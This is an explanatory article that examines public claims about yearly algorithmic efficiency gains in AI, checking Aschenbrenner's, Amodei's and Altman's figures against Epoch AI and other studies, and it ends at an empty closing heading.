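# Public claims about yearly algorithmic efficiency gains in frontier AI

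## What a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency measures

Each year AI developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability, because their methods and data improve. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which that requirement falls, with hardware held constant. At a gain of 4x a year, training a model of the same ability takes a quarter of the computation it took a year earlier. Two public claims about the gain are especially well known. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it at half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so half of one is about 3.2x). In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put it at about 4x a year. Measured rates are very uncertain.

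Forecasters use this number to estimate when AI will reach a given level, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). It also matters for export controls and for rules that apply above a set amount of training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, developers can eventually train dangerous models below the legal threshold, or on small clusters that nobody monitors. The number is also the usual unit in arguments over whether AI could speed up its own development. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after AI takes over research at an AI company.

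### Training compute and the curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

More compute makes a model more able, but with diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of ability. On a chart of ability against compute, where each mark on the horizontal compute axis is ten times the last, the points fall near a rising straight line. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this chart to explain efficiency gains. A better method, such as a new network design or more careful filtering of the training text, moves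 the whole line to the left. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the old and new lines.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its researchers then find a change that gives the same result for half the compute. That change is a compute multiplier of 2x. The laboratory can now match its old model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or use 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method. That larger run has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is its actual compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. If the researchers find another 2x multiplier that does not overlap with the first, the total gain is 4x and the effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute is measured relative to an earlier method, so it always needs a starting date.

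One can also measure the shift vertically, as extra ability for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculates both the horizontal and vertical shifts, with the vertical one in points of ability per year. Public claims of "3x" or "4x" are nearly always about the horizontal shift.

Calculating an efficiency gain requires choosing a measure of model performance. One option is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. An efficiency gain measured in loss therefore excludes gains from that later stage. Benchmarks (standard sets of test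 questions) do reflect those gains, but developers can tune a model to the tests, and a benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.

A new method can also make the line steeper instead of shifting it in parallel. The gain then grows with the size of the run, and a single factor holds only at one scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the clearest experimental case, comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. In the results that Epoch AI reproduces, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. So part of what looks like steady yearly invention may come from running a few old inventions at ever larger scale. Those experiments were tiny by the standards of commercial training, so any claim that the gap keeps widening up to 10²⁶ FLOP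 is an extrapolation.

"Algorithmic" is a loose term here. Better data raises measured efficiency just as better algorithms do, and most measurements cannot separate the two. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for the combination.

### Converting between the units

Some authors state the gain as a yearly factor, others in OOMs per year or as a halving time, meaning the months it takes for the required compute to fall by half. For a yearly factor g:

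OOMs per year = log₁₀(g)

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of gᵗ after t years. It halves when gᵗ = 2, so the halving time is ln 2 / ln g years.

A gain of 4x a year is 0.6 OOMs a year, since log₁₀(4) is 0.60. The halving time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.386, or 6 months, because the requirement halves twice in a year. Over several years the yearly factors multiply and the OOMs add, so three years at 4x come to 64x, or 1.8 OOMs. Small disagreements about g therefore become large ones over a decade.

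### What it costs to train a model

The cost of training a model of fixed ability is the number of operations times the price per operation, and algorithmic efficiency affects only the number of operations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year. With a 4x efficiency gain in the same year, the training cost falls to 0.25 × 0.7 of its former level, a reduction of about 5.7x. Attributing the full 5.7x to algorithmic progress would wrongly include the savings from cheaper hardware.

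The price of computation can also rise. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while the price of using AI models fell. In such a year, the cost of training falls more slowly than the amount of compute it requires.

Efficiency gains don't necessarily reduce total spending, because companies mostly use the savings to train larger models and serve more customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

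### What it costs to use one

Most of the very large yearly figures are about the price of using a model. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and they charge more for the text a model returns than for the text a customer sends.

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Three Observations* (2025), a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. The list prices show a much smaller drop between those two models. The basic version of GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4o mini, a smaller,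 much cheaper multimodal AI model*, which is a sixfold drop on input and a fourfold drop on output. Altman probably had in mind GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024, whose prices of 15 and 60 cents do fit the claim because they were 200 times lower than GPT-4's on input and 100 times lower on output.

Neither comparison yields tenfold a year. Over roughly sixteen months, the 150-fold drop works out to more than 40x a year, and the drop to GPT-4o works out to 3–4x. GPT-4o mini also may not have offered the same "level of AI" as GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reported that people on a public leaderboard preferred the model's chat answers to GPT-4's, but this is only one measure of ability. The tenfold figure is best read as a round number for a broad trend.

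Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured that trend more carefully for Epoch AI. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score at successive dates. Unlike token prices, this measure accounts for newer models often writing far more tokens before they answer. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025 and 0.04 cents with another less than 18 months later.

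That decline is much steeper than the average, perhaps because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall 75x a year at first and 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for an ability nobody else sells, until competition and better technology bring the price down. To the extent that they are right, some of the 13x comes from shrinking profit margins.

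Other cases show more clearly that prices can change independently of training compute. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, and one of its staff credited the engineers who had optimised inference, the running of a finished model (Willison, 2025). The compute used to train o3 was the same before and after the cut. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices during 2026 to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

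Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They first estimated how fast the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell across all models that were good value at the time, then repeated the estimate for open-weight models only. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should stay near the cost of serving it. The difference between the two trends therefore gives a rough measure of shrinking margins. Last, they divided out the 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The table lists the resulting factors for GPQA Diamond and a set of problems modelled on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

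| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Due to competition | Due to hardware | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 3.2x |
| AIME-style problems | 11.7x | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.3x |

The remainder is their estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year on both tests, with 90% intervals from about 1.5x to about 7x or 8x. The two headline rates differ by a factor of more than two, and by this accounting, competition explains nearly all of the difference. The method assumes that sellers of open-weight models earn thin and steady margins. If those sellers also cut their margins over those months, the true remainder is smaller.

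Even the 3x is about inference. It tracks the operations needed to answer a question, which can fall while the operations needed to train the model stay level or rise. A developer may accept less efficient training to make every later answer cheaper, by training a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only expense. So Altman's 10x and Epoch AI's 13x don't measure the same thing as Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's figures, although the numbers look alike. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model has been rising, by 3x to 18x a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length.

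### Catching up and moving the frontier

Even figures about training compute can differ in what they compare. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already has. Progress at the frontier is the extra ability that better methods give to the most advanced model of the day. Catching up is easier, partly because developers can use the earlier model. In distillation, for example, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute. This gain of more than thirtyfold was available only to people who already had BERT, and it would not have helped them build a better model than BERT.

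The measured rate of catch-up also depends on how efficiently the first model to reach a given level of ability used its training compute. If it used far more than it needed, the next model makes the whole field's methods appear to improve sharply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared models from 2023 to 2025 that had each reached a level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by 16x to 60x a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The analysis left out many proprietary models because their training compute is unknown. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, its author acknowledged that this could matter, because OpenAI's o1 reached the performance tier of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and plausibly with less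 compute, and including it would have made the decline in that tier less steep.

Progress at the frontier is harder to observe. By definition, no older model has the new ability, so there is no earlier training run to compare with the new one. An analyst has to estimate what the old methods would have achieved with more compute, such as how good GPT-4 would have been if OpenAI had trained it at ten times the scale with 2023 techniques. Public data on released models is not enough to determine this, and the experiments that could are very expensive at frontier scale.

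## Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year, plus "unhobbling"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. His former colleague Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, also titled *Situational Awareness*, that Aschenbrenner had left "under disputed circumstances".

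The yearly figure comes from the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner observed there that models improve predictably with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, so he used the number of OOMs between two past models as a rough yardstick for future ones. He called this "counting the OOMs". He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

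Aschenbrenner estimated that the physical compute behind leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, and that algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. Together they add about one order of magnitude of effective compute a year. He also included gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, but gave no yearly rate for them.

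### The evidence for 0.5

Aschenbrenner's best data come from image recognition, where researchers published their methods openly for a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected results on ImageNet, a standard test in which models label photographs. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, its training data and its year of publication. The year term captures better methods, because it measures how much a later model outperforms an earlier one with the same compute and data. Comparing it with the compute term turns the improvement into saved compute:

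doubling time of effective compute in years = ln 2 × (compute coefficient / year coefficient)

The mean estimate of the doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is 2.5x a year, or 0.4 OOMs, with an interval from 1.4x to 10x a year. Epoch AI used 0.4 OOMs in a forecasting model based on the result, and Aschenbrenner's 0.5 rounds this up. Over four years, 0.4 OOMs a year comes to 1.6 OOMs, or 40x, while 0.5 comes to 2 OOMs, or the 100x that he quotes. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Epoch AI was also more cautious about applying the rate outside image recognition. Its model multiplied the rate by an uncertain factor with a median of about two thirds, based on a staff poll, and capped total future gains.

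Aschenbrenner describes the long-run record as a straight line and tells readers to trust it. The ImageNet study is not evidence of a steady rate, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed one. They had too little data to estimate the rate year by year, and they warned against concluding that the pace had really been constant. Their estimate also depends on the accuracy level chosen. In their calculations, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month, because early models could barely reach 88% with any amount of compute.

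For language models, Aschenbrenner cites a similar rate from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), noting its wider error bars. He then lists individual improvements since GPT-3. The one with the firmest number is a 2022 finding known as Chinchilla, after the Google DeepMind model that demonstrated it. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. Increasing model size and training text in equal proportion makes better use of the compute, and Aschenbrenner puts the gain at 3x or more at GPT-3's scale.

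The Chinchilla formula, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reproduces, makes it possible to check this. It predicts the pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / D⁰·²⁸

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. By this formula, a model with the best balance of size and training text reaches the same loss with about 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, a 3.0x gain, as Aschenbrenner stated. The gain comes from correcting the balance, so a developer can get it only once.

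Aschenbrenner inferred a further 6x from small changes to the transformer, using a comparison that matches one in *Mamba* (2023), a paper about a rival design. *Mamba* compares a GPT-3-style transformer with an updated version that used higher learning rates and newer components, such as a different way of encoding each word's position. The models had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so even the largest was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and Aschenbrenner claimed the 6x only for small scales. Later experiments on still smaller models, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found smaller gains. Most single changes gave under 2x, and all the changes whose benefit does not grow with scale gave 2.6x together. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an older LSTM network predicted 21.7x, but a model that combined the changes was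 only 7.9x more efficient.

The last kind of evidence is prices. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at its release as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable. Under the Chinchilla rule, the parameter count grows by half as many OOMs as effective compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count, so GPT-4 should have been much more expensive to run. Aschenbrenner inferred that better algorithms had cancelled the increase, and that they accounted for about half of the growth in effective compute between the two models. Physical compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs over that period, which implies another 1.5 to 2 OOMs from algorithms.

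He called the calculation naive in a footnote, because the cost of running a model and the cost of training it can fall independently. The same problem affects his claim that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, fell by "nearly 3 OOMs" in under two years. In his notes, he multiplies a 20x drop between Google's Minerva model and GPT-4 by a 30x drop between GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then rounds the resulting 600x to 1,000x. The 20x drop arises largely because Minerva needed 64 attempts at each problem, so it is weak evidence of any change in the compute needed for training.

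### Why GPT-2 to GPT-4 counts for only 1 to 2 OOMs

At 0.5 OOMs a year, the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 should have brought 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains, but Aschenbrenner estimated 1 to 2. GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, so the start of the period added little, and OpenAI said it had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, months before releasing it. That leaves closer to two years of progress, or 1 OOM, which he treated as a conservative lower bound.

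The estimates for individual improvements roughly agree. Aschenbrenner's 3x and 6x multiply to 18x, or 1.3 OOMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later estimated 3.7x for Chinchilla and 2.6x for the changes that do not depend on scale, which multiply to just under 10x, or 1 OOM. Better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens could raise that total to about 1.7 OOMs, although the estimates for both are very uncertain.

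### The sums to 2027

The table lists Aschenbrenner's totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs). He gave no best guess for physical compute, so the 3 is what his other two best guesses imply.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 3 (implied) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6 | 5 |

Aschenbrenner's ranges add up correctly, but his best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than his headline rates imply. Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year from compute and 0.5 from algorithms give 4 OOMs. With 2 OOMs from algorithms, reaching 5 requires 3 from compute, which he called plausible, but he considered only 2 very likely. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 recovers most of the extra OOM, because the end of 2027 is almost five years later and one OOM a year gives about 4.8. But Aschenbrenner wrote of four years,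 and his 2 OOMs from algorithms equal four years at 0.5.

To illustrate the total, he said that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train a model of the same level in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this requires a speed-up of 5.1 OOMs, close to his best guess of 5, which would bring the time down to 1.3 minutes. With the 4 OOMs from the headline rates, training would take 13 minutes, and at the bottom of his range it would take more than two hours. Most of the speed-up comes from the bigger cluster. With only the 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, training on GPT-4's original hardware would take about 22 hours. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the calculation ignores the difficulty of splitting one short run across so many chips, and suggested that training 1,440 such models in a day might be closer to reality.

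### Unhobbling

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but is hard to use. Aschenbrenner's examples of unhobbling include training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step, giving it tools such as a web browser, and "scaffolding", which is software that takes a model through a task in stages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of its agent tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training, tools and scaffolding raised this to nearly 40%, all with the same base model.

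Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to express such gains in units of training compute. For each technique they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", meaning how many times more training compute a model without the technique would need to match the score of a model with it. They ran no experiments of their own, and usually searched published results for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. Most techniques had gains above 5x and some above 20x, and Aschenbrenner based his range of 5x to 30x on these estimates. The table gives some of their results.

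| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts and maths, none on translation | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | About 9x on two maths benchmarks, less on others | Up to 10x |
| An agent that searches over possible actions (LATS) | Over 10x on a coding benchmark | About 80x |
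| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26x on a maths benchmark | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x in raters' preference, none on many benchmarks | Unchanged |

Aschenbrenner's claim that human feedback was worth a more than 100-fold increase in model size comes from the InstructGPT result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times its size. Davidson and colleagues point out that this comparison overstates the technique's benefit, because the training optimises for the same preferences that the raters then express.

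Aschenbrenner's figure for chain of thought, over 10x on maths and reasoning, is also a little high. On two sets of maths problems, a Google model with 62 billion parameters improved more from reasoning step by step than from being scaled up about 9x, to 540 billion parameters. Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size, so the true gain from chain of thought was probably smaller. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains with newer models.

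The largest gain Aschenbrenner considered was hypothetical. He estimated that models in 2024 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work and require 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute when the model is used. He converted this into training compute using a result from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), in which Jones trained programs to play Hex. A program given ten times more training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during the game. Since 15x is about 1.2 OOMs, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would replace about 3.3 OOMs of training. Aschenbrenner gave the figure as 3.

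He made the estimate conditional on language models behaving like Hex programs, which is a strong assumption. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, a range of only 2.7 OOMs, in a game with simple rules and a clear winner. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that this change was equivalent to about 10x (1 OOM) more pretraining compute, although the early reasoning models ran for far less than months.

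Adding these multiples to the 0.5 OOMs a year would be a mistake, because 0.5 is a rate and the 9x from chain of thought, for example, is a one-time gain. The gains are also specific to certain tasks, whereas more pretraining improves a model at almost everything, and several of the techniques require much more compute every time someone uses the model. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques applied to the same task would together yield much less than the product of their separate gains. Expressing a gain as a multiple of training compute also breaks down when extra training barely helps. For Minerva's performance on MATH, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000x, which is hard to take literally. Where no unaided model can do a task at all, as with browsing the web, no meaningful multiple can be calculated.

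Aschenbrenner recognised that unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale as compute and algorithmic efficiency, and his main graph of effective compute shows base models only. He still judged unhobbling to be about as important as each of the other two, and wrote that algorithmic progress as a whole, meaning efficiency and unhobbling together, was "maybe even a majority" of the gains. At his headline rates, compute and efficiency each contribute 0.5 OOMs a year, so any gain from unhobbling gives algorithms the larger share. On his other figures, algorithms have the larger share only if unhobbling is worth more than 1 OOM in his best guess for 2027, and 1.5 to 3 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

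### What could slow the trend

Aschenbrenner's most immediate worry was the "data wall". Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text helps less and less, with almost no benefit after about 16 passes. He saw a real chance that this would stall progress. But he guessed that companies would get past it, for instance with machine-written training data or reinforcement learning, and that success might even push progress above the trend.

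Aschenbrenner also expected efficiency gains to become harder to find as researchers used up the easy ones. He thought growing investment in the search would offset this, since a 3x gain would be worth tens of billions of dollars to a company with a large cluster. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly rate have risen since 2024. But his argument for a steady rate depends on money and talent continuing to grow quickly, and he did not think they could do so for long. He argued that by the early 2030s, spending would be near the limit of what the economy could bear and most suitable researchers would already work on AI. He expected algorithmic progress to slow from then on, though he considered this the most uncertain part of his forecast for that decade.

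## Amodei's fourfold a year, and what companies have said since

In January 2025, seven months after *Situational Awareness*, Dario Amodei gave a figure of 4x a year (0.6 OOMs), slightly higher than Aschenbrenner's 3.2x. His essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, came out about a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had come close to the leading American models at a much lower reported cost. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that this did not weaken the case for US export controls on AI chips, partly because a cheap new model was to be expected if training costs were already falling 4x a year.

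### A guess that starts from an older measurement

Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds compute multipliers. Multipliers of about 1.2x are frequent, 2x ones are occasional, and 10x ones are rare. If the benefits don't overlap, two 2x multipliers or about eight 1.2x multipliers in a year give a 4x gain. At that rate, a single 10x discovery equals 20 months of progress.

Amodei based the 4x on an earlier rate of 1.68x a year, from a paper his team at OpenAI published in 2020, rather than on a list of such discoveries. He thought the pace had "probably sped up significantly since" and noted that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware. He guessed that "the number today is maybe ~4x/year", but the essay has no calculation leading from 1.68x to 4x. As the head of Anthropic, he had seen results that outsiders had not, which gives the guess some weight, but nobody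 else can check it.

The older rate comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer networks, mostly with standard settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet photograph test. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, with half as many operations in each pass. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months, which is equivalent to a 1.68-fold efficiency gain per year (2^(12/16)).

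The result depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x, or about 1.6x a year. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell during training, which often made the newer networks look 2x to 4x more efficient with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The 1.68x rate measures progress in matching one old image classifier. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in translation, Go and Dota, and were unsure how far any of these trends applied to other tasks.

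### What the 4x includes

Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so cheaper or faster chips could not affect their result. Amodei counts money instead, and in his example a 2x multiplier lets a company get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. He includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, and adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Later in the essay he uses 4x as the yearly decline of the whole "cost curve", although his guess could be read as covering algorithms alone.

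Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, another image network, had fallen 10x, while entrants in a competition called DAWNBench had cut the dollar cost of the same result 184x, from $2,323 to $12.60. The cost fell further because it also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

If hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, the estimate Gundlach and colleagues used, a 4x fall in total cost leaves a gain of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8x from algorithms and engineering. This is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Engineering that makes fuller use of the chips lowers the cost without reducing the number of operations, so on this reading the gain in algorithmic efficiency would be even smaller.

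### The DeepSeek arithmetic

Amodei applied the rate to DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model underneath R1. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost about $6 million to train. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and was still better at some key tasks, such as real-world coding. He reasoned that normal progress should by then have made a model of Sonnet's level 3x to 4x cheaper to train. He also placed V3 about 2x behind on the scaling curve, which meant that a model of its level would have cost half as much as Sonnet even with the older methods. Multiplying the two factors, he concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8x less than the American models.

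The 8x figure is the top of his range, since multiplying 3x–4x by 2 gives 6x–8x. It also depends on a full year between the models. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 9–12 months before the essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and elsewhere he puts the gap at 7–10 months.

| Gap between the models | Fall in cost at 4x a year | With 2x for a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2x | 4.5x |
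| 9 months | 2.8x | 5.7x |
| 10 months | 3.2x | 6.3x |
| 12 months | 4.0x | 8.0x |

Given the 7–10 month gap, a $6 million V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost between $27 million and $38 million. That range fits "a few $10M's", which supports Amodei's main point that V3 was not a dramatic break from the trend. He also called DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that", but these numbers are not enough to show that. If Sonnet cost $45 million, for example, V3 was 7.5x cheaper and somewhat ahead of the trend.

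The argument also holds only if the 4x guess is about right. At the older rate of 1.68x a year, a full year of gains multiplied by the 2x allowance gives only 3.4x, so V3 would be ahead of the trend unless Sonnet cost about $20 million or less to train.

Amodei also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about 10x less to use. That is 10^(12/15), or 6.3x a year, while 4x a year would give only 5.7x over 15 months. He described DeepSeek's cost reduction as less steep than this. But an 8x fall in a year is steeper than 6.3x, so his comparison holds only after removing the 2x allowance for V3's lower quality, which leaves 4x. It also compares the price of using a model with the cost of training one.

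Amodei stood to benefit from a high estimate. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. If costs normally fall quickly, V3 is less remarkable and is weaker evidence that the controls had failed. But he was open about his position on the controls, and he made some assumptions in DeepSeek's favour. He accepted its $6 million figure, set aside reports that it had trained on the outputs of Western models, and considered the 2x allowance generous to V3.

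### Spending the savings

Amodei also argued that efficiency gains don't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. On a hypothetical scale he gave, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If efficiency doubles, reaching 60% costs $50 million. A company with $100 million would still spend all of it, and on this scale its model would solve about 66%. Each chip is then worth more, which is why he thought DeepSeek's success made export controls more important.

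Spending has kept rising, as Amodei expected. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year. Anthropic's 4x matches Amodei's figure by coincidence, since it is the growth of a budget that also pays for research and serving customers.

A smaller share of the money has gone into larger training runs than outsiders assumed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that the growth in capabilities over the past few years had come mainly from algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, machine-written training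 data and reinforcement learning.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. He said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its peers. The figure includes post-training, according to a LessWrong discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One commenter there noted that "most" does not rule out higher totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

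None of these statements gives a yearly factor. "Dominated" could describe a wide range of rates, and a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't show how much training compute grew beneath it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already below that ceiling in early 2025, when Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that its future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies probably have the data. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish figures.

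### Better scores from the same pretraining

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November and suggested using them to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of model ability. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reported from his charts, where a lower loss is better.

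| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their models' losses cannot be compared. The AECI scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their publicly available form.

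Anthropic's three Sonnets gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss, and OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss. An efficiency gain calculated from loss would be about 1x across the three Sonnets, or no progress. A gain calculated from benchmark scores would be larger, but calculating it would require knowing how much compute Anthropic used for each model's reinforcement learning, which the table does not include.

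### Is progress speeding up?

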